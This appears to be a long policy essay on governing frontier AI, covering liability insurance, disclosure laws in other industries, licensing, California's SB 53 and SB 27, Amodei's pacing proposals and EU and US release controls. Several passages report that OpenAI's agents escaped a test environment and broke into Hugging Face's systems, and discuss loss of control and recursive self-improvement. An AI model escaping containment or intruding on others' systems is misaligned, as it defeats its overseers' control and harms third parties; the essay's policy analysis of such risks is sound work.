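Damages also come after the harm. This is tolerable for a car accident, because the award compensates the victim and gives other manufacturers a reason to be careful. After an irreversible loss of control over an AI system, there might be no functioning court to award damages and no other company left to deter. A court can issue an injunction before the harm, but only if someone outside the company knows about the danger and can convince a judge that it is real.

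### Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed ways to fix the first of these problems. Developers of advanced AI would have to carry liability insurance, so that money would be available after an accident. Insurers would also have reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident revealed a risk too large to insure.

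The insurance proposal may be hard to carry out. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers also have little past data from which to calculate a premium. American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, a pool funded by the industry raises the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law limits liability beyond that. A similar scheme for AI would pay for a fairly large accident and give insurers a reason to inspect the companies. It would do little about the worst outcomes, because an insurer with a $500 million limit loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

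Suppose the developer that skipped the $10 million precaution also created, through the same carelessness, a 10% chance of a small accident with $1 million in damage. To make the company bear the $500 million of expected catastrophic harm through punitive damages for such near misses, a court would divide $500 million by 10% and add the resulting $5 billion to the award. The prospect of such an award would have given the company a strong reason to buy the precaution, even though the catastrophe never happened.

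Such an award would be 5,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In 1993, however, it had upheld a ratio of 526 to one, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm, so a court might allow the proposed award. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and a small change in its estimate would change the award by billions. The threat of such an award would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses.

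A legislature could make the amounts more predictable by setting fines for particular kinds of near miss, with a reduction for prompt reporting. It would still have to choose the fines without good evidence on the probabilities, but unlike a jury, it could revise the fines every year for the whole industry.

### Sector regulators

Regulators in medicine, finance and infrastructure mainly supervise the organisations that use AI. Some of their powers also affect the companies that supply it.

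| Sector | What American regulators can do | Effect on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Require authorisation before a company sells certain AI-based devices | Direct if the developer sells the device; slight if doctors use a general chatbot |
| Banking | Examine how banks manage their AI systems, and inspect some outside suppliers | Banks demand evidence and contract terms; officials may examine the service |
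| Electricity | Enforce cybersecurity standards on grid operators, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day | Operators limit what an AI agent can reach |

Sector regulators know what a failure would look like in their own industries, and they can strengthen likely targets whichever model an attacker uses. This is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. A large hospital group or bank can also influence developers that health and banking regulators don't supervise, by refusing to buy a model without proof of certain tests.

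None of these sector regulators is responsible for a test inside an AI laboratory. Escaped agents can attack any computer they reach, including those of companies like Hugging Face, which is not a hospital, a bank or a power company. Even if every sector regulator did its job well, nobody would be checking whether OpenAI's test environment was secure. Sector regulation can reduce the damage from an escape but has little effect on the cause.

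### Competition law and utility rules

*Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) divides the AI business into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Public debate concentrates on chips and harmful content, but Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, thinks the cloud layer deserves more attention. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of that layer. They also design chips, build models and invest in AI companies, and Ramzanali says they have given companies they invest in priority over start-ups for computing power.

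Ramzanali's remedies come from the regulation of railways and other utilities. Early in the twentieth century, railway companies controlled 90% of the coal market, and first the states and then Congress banned discriminatory pricing. Interoperability rules would make it easier for cloud customers to switch providers. A non-discrimination rule would require a provider to offer a start-up the same terms as its own AI division. Structural separation, the most drastic option, would stop one company from owning both the cloud and the models that depend on it.

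These measures are serious ways to address concentrated economic power, but their effect on catastrophic risk is uncertain. Cheaper access to computing could produce more frontier developers, which would increase competitive pressure and give regulators more companies to supervise. A non-discrimination rule could also stop a cloud provider from turning away a reckless customer, unless the rule included a safety exception.

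Competition law can obstruct safety measures more directly. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they publicly agreed to slow down AI development together. The users will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and didn't just give similar speeches. If they can, the companies' good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. A slowdown that Congress ordered would not have this problem, so ordinary law gives even the companies a reason to prefer a statute to a voluntary pact.

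### The federal effort to override state AI laws

Most of the enforcement described here comes from the states, and since 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to limit what states can do about AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. That November, some members tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected in a letter to Congress, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). They wanted to remain free to use existing laws and to write new ones.

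Trump's December 2025 order then created the task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state AI rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and its equivalents remain valid until Congress acts or a court rules against them. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 while stressing the need to regulate AI, according to Swenson. That makes Congress less likely to remove state rules without replacing them.

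How much state law survived a federal override would depend on the override's wording. The draft Great American AI Act would most obviously target the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws, because they specifically regulate AI development. The Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance, negligence and product liability apply to every business, so they would probably remain, which would let California continue its case against OpenAI.

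General state laws would be less useful without SB 53. A developer could withdraw its safety framework and stop sending incident reports, which would leave a consumer protection lawyer with fewer of its claims to test. OpenAI might also argue that a court order telling it how to contain its agents is in effect a state rule on model development. Congress could prevent that argument with a clause that expressly preserves general state law and the orders courts make under it.

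The same clause would also matter in a bill that gave the federal government strong powers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients could not bring most state-law claims over the design of a medical device that federal officials had approved in detail, because the federal statute barred states from adding different requirements. If Congress copied that wording into a law on frontier AI, a developer with federal approval might escape state lawsuits it faces today.

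## What disclosure rules achieved in other industries

Disclosure laws for frontier AI are too new to measure whether they make developers safer. But American governments have required disclosure from factories, restaurants, water suppliers and mines since the 1980s, and economists have studied the results. The clearest improvements came where companies had to publicise violations of rules that regulators were already enforcing. This supports combining disclosure with binding standards more than it supports using disclosure alone.

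### How publishing information can change behaviour

In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explained how a rule that only requires information can change what a company does. The book's chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* calls the process an "action cycle". It has four links:

1. A company publishes information.
2. Someone outside the company notices and understands it.
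3. That person makes a different decision because of it.
4. The company responds to the decision, or to the fear of it, by improving.

A disclosure rule works only if four steps all happen. For example, a restaurant posts a poor hygiene grade, a passer-by sees it, the passer-by eats next door instead, and the owner responds by cleaning the kitchen. If each step had an 80% chance of happening, independently of the others, all four would happen only 41% of the time. The last step can also fail while appearing to succeed, when a company improves the number it publishes but not what the number is supposed to measure.

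### Restaurant grades

Restaurant grades in Los Angeles County were the book's model case. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited these restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records, tax data and hospital admissions from before and after the grades were introduced. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Scores had previously made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but restaurants with an A now took in 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. That fall is important evidence that hygiene improved, because higher scores alone could have meant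 only that inspectors had become more lenient.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades, and people cited the hospital result in 61% of the local debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Yet nobody had re-examined that result for almost 15 years. The paper extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and that illness in Los Angeles was already falling from that peak. The original method also detected almost the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. With those counties as the comparison group and a corrected model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

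Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, answered that the fall is still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accept that it is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest this may be because the grades also improved restaurants in nearby counties. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, since the decline began years before the first grade card.

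The reanalysis did not retest the findings on scores and revenue, so customers may well have responded to the grades. But without the hospital result, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) had already given some reason to doubt the inspectors. It studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

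### Drinking-water reports

The evidence on drinking water is better. Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations of federal limits. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must send it to every household, while smaller ones have easier ways to comply.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, by Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, covers 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Large suppliers had been breaking a rule about once every two years. After they were required to mail customers annual reports on water quality, their total violations fell by 30% to 44% and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

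In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) used national records from 46,900 suppliers between 1990 and 2001. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones that had 500 customers or fewer and only had to provide it on request, then compared how violations changed in each group. Publication reduced health-based violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted until the data ended. However, the main estimate disappears if the comparison leaves out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers. Disclosure may therefore have done little to reduce violations among the small suppliers that make up about 91% of the industry.

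The reports' success is surprising because most households can't change their water supplier. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. They changed their minds after seeing the national data. Suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income or politics, so Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that the yearly report led operators to learn and improve their procedures. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the reports had improved little over the years, which also suggests that readers were not demanding much.

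If this explanation is right, a disclosure rule can work even when few people read the disclosures. That would be encouraging for frontier AI, because few members of the public will read a safety framework. But Baker and colleagues arrived at the explanation mainly by ruling out alternatives, and they had no data on what individual operators changed.

They also could not rule out gaming, which earlier research had found among water suppliers. A large supplier broke the rule on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of a month's samples tested positive. A supplier with 3 positive samples out of 50, or 6%, could take another 20 samples and, if all were clean, lower the share to 4.3% and comply with the rule, although the water was the same. An AI developer could similarly repeat a test for dangerous capabilities until the average score fell below its threshold.

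### Mine-safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include safety citations in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency had been publishing these records online since 2000, but investors were unlikely to find them on its website, which ranked 54,506th in the country by traffic. The law put the same information in front of investors.

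*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners didn't have to report. At the covered mines, citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the others, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. Public anger after the disaster might have affected large companies more than small ones, so the researchers also examined a 2006 law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups had responded to that law in the same way.

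Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company had to announce that inspectors had found an imminent danger, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. The study is good evidence that the same facts can have more effect when they reach people who know how to use them. SB 53 lets a developer publish its framework on its own website, where an investor would have to look for it.

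### Pollution inventories

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known American disclosure law, but its results are harder to interpret. Congress created it after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains that factories have had to report their toxic emissions publicly every year since 1988. Many of these emissions are legal, so the inventory comes closer than water reports to testing the effect of disclosure alone.

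In *Information as Regulation*, Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most on the day the emissions data came out later cut their emissions more than other firms in their industry. Investor pressure could explain this, but the firms with the worst figures may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

The more serious problem is that the inventory measures the weight of the chemicals released rather than the danger they pose. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states distributed the raw data themselves, factories released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to people's health hardly changed. If a factory replaces 100 tons of a mild solvent with 5 tons of a potent carcinogen, its reported total falls by 95%, but its neighbours may be in more danger.

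Factories also calculate their own figures. Large falls in reported air emissions did not always match what government monitors measured. Reported figures can be too high, too. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate alarming emissions figures for Portland on the Environmental Protection Agency's public website, and it turned out that "none of it was true". Nobody had corrected the figures, so it seems nobody had been using them.

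A newer programme makes large sources of greenhouse gases report their emissions. According to *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, power plants in the programme reduced their rate of carbon dioxide emissions by 7%, and plants owned by publicly traded companies reduced theirs more. But companies that also owned plants outside the programme shifted some emissions to those plants. AI developers might similarly escape a compute threshold by moving research to smaller models.

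### The argument that mandated disclosure fails

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) that mandated disclosure rarely works, since the rules neither inform people nor improve their decisions. They blame the politics that produce the rules, the incentives of the companies that have to disclose and, above all, ordinary people's limited ability to use the information. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

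A disclosure rule could do harm by taking the place of a rule that would work. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue that policymakers should decide which problems need "meaningful regulatory responses" and then look seriously for a response that would help. Supporters of a frontier regime worry that transparency laws could likewise displace more effective rules.

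The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach by ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. The professors' best examples involve fine print and online terms that nobody reads before clicking "agree". Disclosure to experts, investors and regulators is different because reading disclosures is part of their job. One analyst who understands a company's safety record can influence its share price on behalf of thousands of people who have never looked at the record. The mine study supports this reply, and so does the Midas Project's discovery that OpenAI's system cards lacked the risk tiers in its framework.

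However, this reply fixes only the second link. An expert who understands a worrying system card still has to persuade someone to make a different decision, and the developer has to care about that decision.

### What tobacco and oil companies concealed

Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco and oil as examples of what can happen when companies keep knowledge of a danger to themselves. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but they paid for a campaign to make the science look unsettled. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The first American warning labels, which appeared in 1966, contained a single cautious line. The industry had fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on every packet. A legal settlement in 1998 cost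 the companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

Oil companies also knew about the dangers of climate change. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

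These cases don't prove that a disclosure law would have prevented the harm, though the concealment looks terrible. Independent scientists had already published the link between smoking and cancer, and academic climate projections agreed with the oil companies' own. Opening the companies' files would mainly have made their denials harder to believe. Frontier AI companies could hide more, because outside scientists can't study a model that exists only inside a company. The case for making AI developers disclose what they know is therefore stronger than it was for tobacco companies, provided they have looked for the danger.

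Bommasani and colleagues say they aren't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. They also cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as examples of policy that worked well. Seat belts alone have saved more than 8,900 American lives a year over four decades, according to an official estimate. All three rest on binding requirements. Carmakers had to install the belts and could not have complied just by publishing crash statistics.

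### Reporting alongside licences in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation and nuclear power have highly developed systems for reporting incidents, and in both industries the regulator that learns from the reports can also stop a dangerous activity.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the crew of another airline had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such near misses, removed the names and circulated the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The waiver is attractive because the FAA can otherwise suspend the pilot's licence, so a regulator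 with no serious penalty to waive would have less to offer in exchange for reports.

The FAA also certifies airlines and aircraft designs and can ground a fleet, but these powers help only if it uses them. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Despite this estimate, the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA grounded it only after a second crash in March 2019, which brought total deaths to 346.

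In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and survived. Eighteen months later nearly the same sequence caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, whose operators had never heard about the earlier event. The industry then set up an organisation to share such lessons. American plants must now notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of serious events within hours and usually send a written analysis within 60 days. The commission also licenses every reactor, stations inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown.

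SB 53 copies the reporting half of these systems, but it doesn't let the state office that receives the reports suspend a model's use.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The table compares frontier AI with the water, mining and restaurant cases.

| Condition that helps disclosure work | Other industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can read everything | No: 46,900 water suppliers in the national study | Yes: about five leading developers |
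| Outsiders can measure the risk | Mostly: laboratory tests and inspections against fixed limits | Mostly no: developers choose many of the tests, and nobody has an agreed measure of loss of control |
| Harm is frequent enough to count | Yes: violations, injuries and illnesses every year | No for catastrophes, though near misses occur |
| Readers have a reason to respond | Often: diners avoid illness, and investors avoid losses | Weakly: customers can't judge safety and bear little of the risk |
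| A regulator enforces standards behind the disclosure | Yes | Partly: SB 53 enforces the developer's own promises |

The small number of developers is an advantage because a few specialists could read every framework and system card, compare them and notice what is missing. But five companies are too few for a reliable comparison, so nobody will be able to evaluate the disclosure laws as Baker and colleagues evaluated the water reports.

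Disclosure rules for frontier AI could repeat the problem with the Toxics Release Inventory because risk is difficult to measure. If governments require developers to publish whatever is easiest to count, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, developers will improve that number first, even though it may have little to do with whether an agent would try to escape from a test.

Without routine harms to count, it is harder to tell whether a law works. Suppose frontier AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and a disclosure law reduces it by a third, as the water reports did with violations. The average wait for a catastrophe would lengthen from 100 years to 150. That would be a huge benefit, but nobody could detect it within a decade. Near misses are the best substitute for counting harms, as long as developers look for them and report them consistently.

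Disclosure is least likely to work through customers. A diner who ignores a bad hygiene grade may fall ill, but a company that buys the most capable coding model bears almost none of the risk that the same model will help someone make a pathogen. A warning can even serve as an advertisement. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, it also told customers that the model was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Investors may react the same way, unless they expect the danger to lead to lawsuits, fines or a ban. Mine owners' shares fell after a safety warning partly because regulators could fine them or close the mine.

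Large customers, insurers and employees can put some pressure on developers. But the people who would suffer most in a catastrophe are mostly outside the market, and they depend on governments to read the reports for them. SB 53 lets the state sue a large developer that breaks its promises. If the developer keeps its promises but its model is dangerous anyway, an official can warn the legislature.

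## Licences, release approval and shutdown powers

Under SB 53, an official who learns that a model is dangerous can warn the legislature but can't stop the developer from using or releasing it. A frontier regime would give somebody that power. By December 2026 the EU had a version of this power, California was considering several others, and the Trump administration had taken control of some releases without a law written for the purpose.

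### Why frontier models might need special powers

Anderljung and colleagues start from a weakness in regulation by sector. A health regulator can supervise hospitals because it knows in advance which hospitals exist and what could go wrong in them. A general-purpose model may have dangerous abilities that nobody has noticed, and those most likely to exploit them are criminals and hostile governments, which no sector regulator supervises.

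Some of these abilities may appear without warning. A language model's overall performance improves smoothly with more training, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Persian, have seemed to jump from almost nothing. Researchers dispute how sudden the jumps are. The argument doesn't depend much on the answer, because a model can also improve after its developer has finished testing it. Customers train it on new data or connect it to other software, and early users found that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems. Tests may therefore understate what a determined user could get the model to do a year later.

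Once a model is in wide use, people keep finding ways around its safeguards, and its capabilities spread. Training the leading models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one cost far less. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the trained parameters on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had built a model that outperformed it. Someone can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

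A developer may therefore release or lose a dangerous model before anyone knows it is dangerous, and nobody can take it back afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that the government should be able to act before release and possibly during development. But they think licensing is justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They warn that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

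The incidents of summer 2026 support the case for acting during development, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, when a rule about releases would not have applied. Mythos is weaker support for the fear of hidden capabilities, because Anthropic noticed what it could do to other people's software and restricted access to the model.

### How each power would work

A licence can cover a company or an activity. To get one, a developer might have to show that it protects its models from theft and assesses the risks before each large training run. An agency would then inspect the company and could suspend the licence if the company broke the conditions. Most licensing systems control what a business may sell, but a few also cover research. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before flight tests, and most people who hold certain dangerous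 pathogens must register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. Licensing AI development is awkward because the agency must decide before the model exists, so in practice it would be judging the company.

Release approval comes later, when a finished model can be tested. Someone still has to decide which test results justify refusing approval. Anderljung and colleagues sketched a four-level scale that an agency could adapt.

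| Assessed risk | Example given in 2023 | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release without extra restrictions |
| None found, but much uncertainty | Assistant that can digest scientific literature but has no new ideas | Release with close monitoring, for perhaps a year |
| Severe risk from some uses | Assistant that helps create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
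| Severe risk that safeguards can't reduce enough | Assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

Frontier models have moved past the second row, since their new ideas can now settle famous open problems in mathematics. Most hard cases would fall in the third row, where the decision depends on how well the safeguards work. A company that is refused can improve its safeguards and apply again. Requiring approval before release would still leave the company free to use the model internally.

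Companies can move faster under binding standards because nobody has to approve a release in advance. However, the enforcing authority usually acts after a breach. Anderljung and colleagues would let it bar the worst offenders from the market, so the standards would work rather like a licence that every company starts with and can lose.

An emergency shutdown order would make a developer stop running a model. It works only if the developer already tracks where every copy is running and can cut off both customers and its own agents. The model also has to be safe to switch off. If a hospital relied on one to monitor patients, a sudden shutdown could kill someone, so Anderljung and colleagues advise against such uses unless there are robust backup measures. An order can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Officials also need to hear of the danger in time, and SB 53's usual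 deadline of 15 days for reporting an incident would be much too long.

The newest idea is to limit how companies use AI to build better AI. A government could cap the computing power used for this research, or make a company wait before using a new model for it. These limits could apply even if nobody had found a problem with a particular model. They are meant to keep recursive self-improvement from happening too fast for the people responsible for checking it.

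### SB 1047 and the reasons for its veto

SB 1047, the California bill of 2024, would have relied on binding duties rather than licences or release approval. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a statement of compliance. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check on customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

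The developer would have first judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. One set of proposed amendments went further towards a permanent regulator. According to the California State Assembly, the amendments placed a Frontier Model Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and let the division update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

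Newsom's best-known objection was that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or made important decisions, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted any California law to rest on empirical evidence.

The complaint about settings looks weaker now, since OpenAI's agents were not working in a risky setting when they escaped. The demand for evidence was more reasonable in 2024, and it led to the expert report behind SB 53. But the new law lost some useful precautions. The California State Assembly pointed out in an analysis that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

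### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring about the other three sooner. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four dangers, and the law would need to guard against political favouritism.

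That proposal was mostly about releases. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was arguing that companies had to slow the improvement of the models themselves, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then outlined legislation with five elements:

1. risk assessments
2. outside testing and audits
3. embedded evaluators
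4. a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
5. powers to pace the frontier as a whole, including by blocking risky training

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the 14-day wait could grow over time.

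Anthropic is thus asking for a legally required wait four to six times as long as its own. The two positions are consistent because a company that waits alone falls behind competitors that don't, whereas a law would slow them all. The size of the gap suggests that voluntary delays can be expected to achieve little.

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His plan would add special powers while leaving ordinary law in place. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he writes that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability.

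The proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

### California's November recommendations and SB 27

On November 18, two years after the veto, Newsom's administration announced recommendations for stronger powers than SB 1047 had contained (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards for AI companies instead of letting them write their own, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

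Four outside experts advised on the report, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper with Anderljung and colleagues. According to the governor's announcement, the standards would apply to "all AI companies". That is far broader than any frontier law so far, and a small company could not realistically meet every listed requirement. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign the resulting bills.

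Legislators introduced the first of those bills on December 7. AB 1 would add embedded evaluators and emergency orders to SB 53. A separate package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most detailed attempt to slow AI research. Attorney General Bonta co-sponsors it.

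Under SB 27, large developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would cap the computing power used to build more capable systems, and the governor's Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* explains that the office could also require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research. Before taking any of these steps, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

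Mowshowitz describes the compute limits as proportional, which would let a company expand its research by buying more chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the state lets it use half of them for research. If it buys another 100,000, it can double its research to 100,000 chips without breaking the limit, as long as it finds other work for the rest. That would be easier for a company with many paying customers than for one that mainly does research. A fixed limit would avoid the problem, but the state would have to keep revising it as companies learned to do more with each chip.

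The bill's accounting would also cause arguments. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can be both safety research and product development, and a company short of research capacity would have a strong incentive to call it safety research. The independent evaluators would have to settle such cases every month.

Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 anyway, though he says he would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly. He now thinks the state has to take that risk because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Readers who expect slower progress have less reason to accept a rule with these flaws. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act could also conflict with such controls.

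### What the European Commission can already do

The European Union has the strongest frontier AI regime in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also order the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first negotiate with the developer and make the developer's commitments binding. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

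The Commission has something like the power to take a model off the market, but it doesn't approve models before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the compute threshold, and can launch the model without waiting for an answer.

So far it has only asked questions. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Bloomberg reported on December 4. The companies may argue that the incidents fall under the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. If a court agreed, even the EU could not have stopped the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, though it could still act against a model already on the market.

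### How Washington controlled releases without a licensing law

The US government began to control releases in 2026 without deciding to create a special regime for frontier AI. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary arrangement with developers and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

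Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Export controls restrict what goes to foreigners, so they are poorly suited to an online service with users worldwide. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release and knew who the partners were. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier developers but didn't publish it.

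*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. The Center is a progressive think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but the central facts don't depend on its politics, since OpenAI itself disclosed the government's request. The Center can't prove its claim that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, though the timing makes this plausible.

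Under an ordinary licensing law, a company knows what it has to prove and can appeal. Here nobody outside the administration and the companies knew the standard GPT-5.6 had to meet. Anthropic also had poor options in court, because the export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but those are harder to win than a claim that an agency ignored the evidence.

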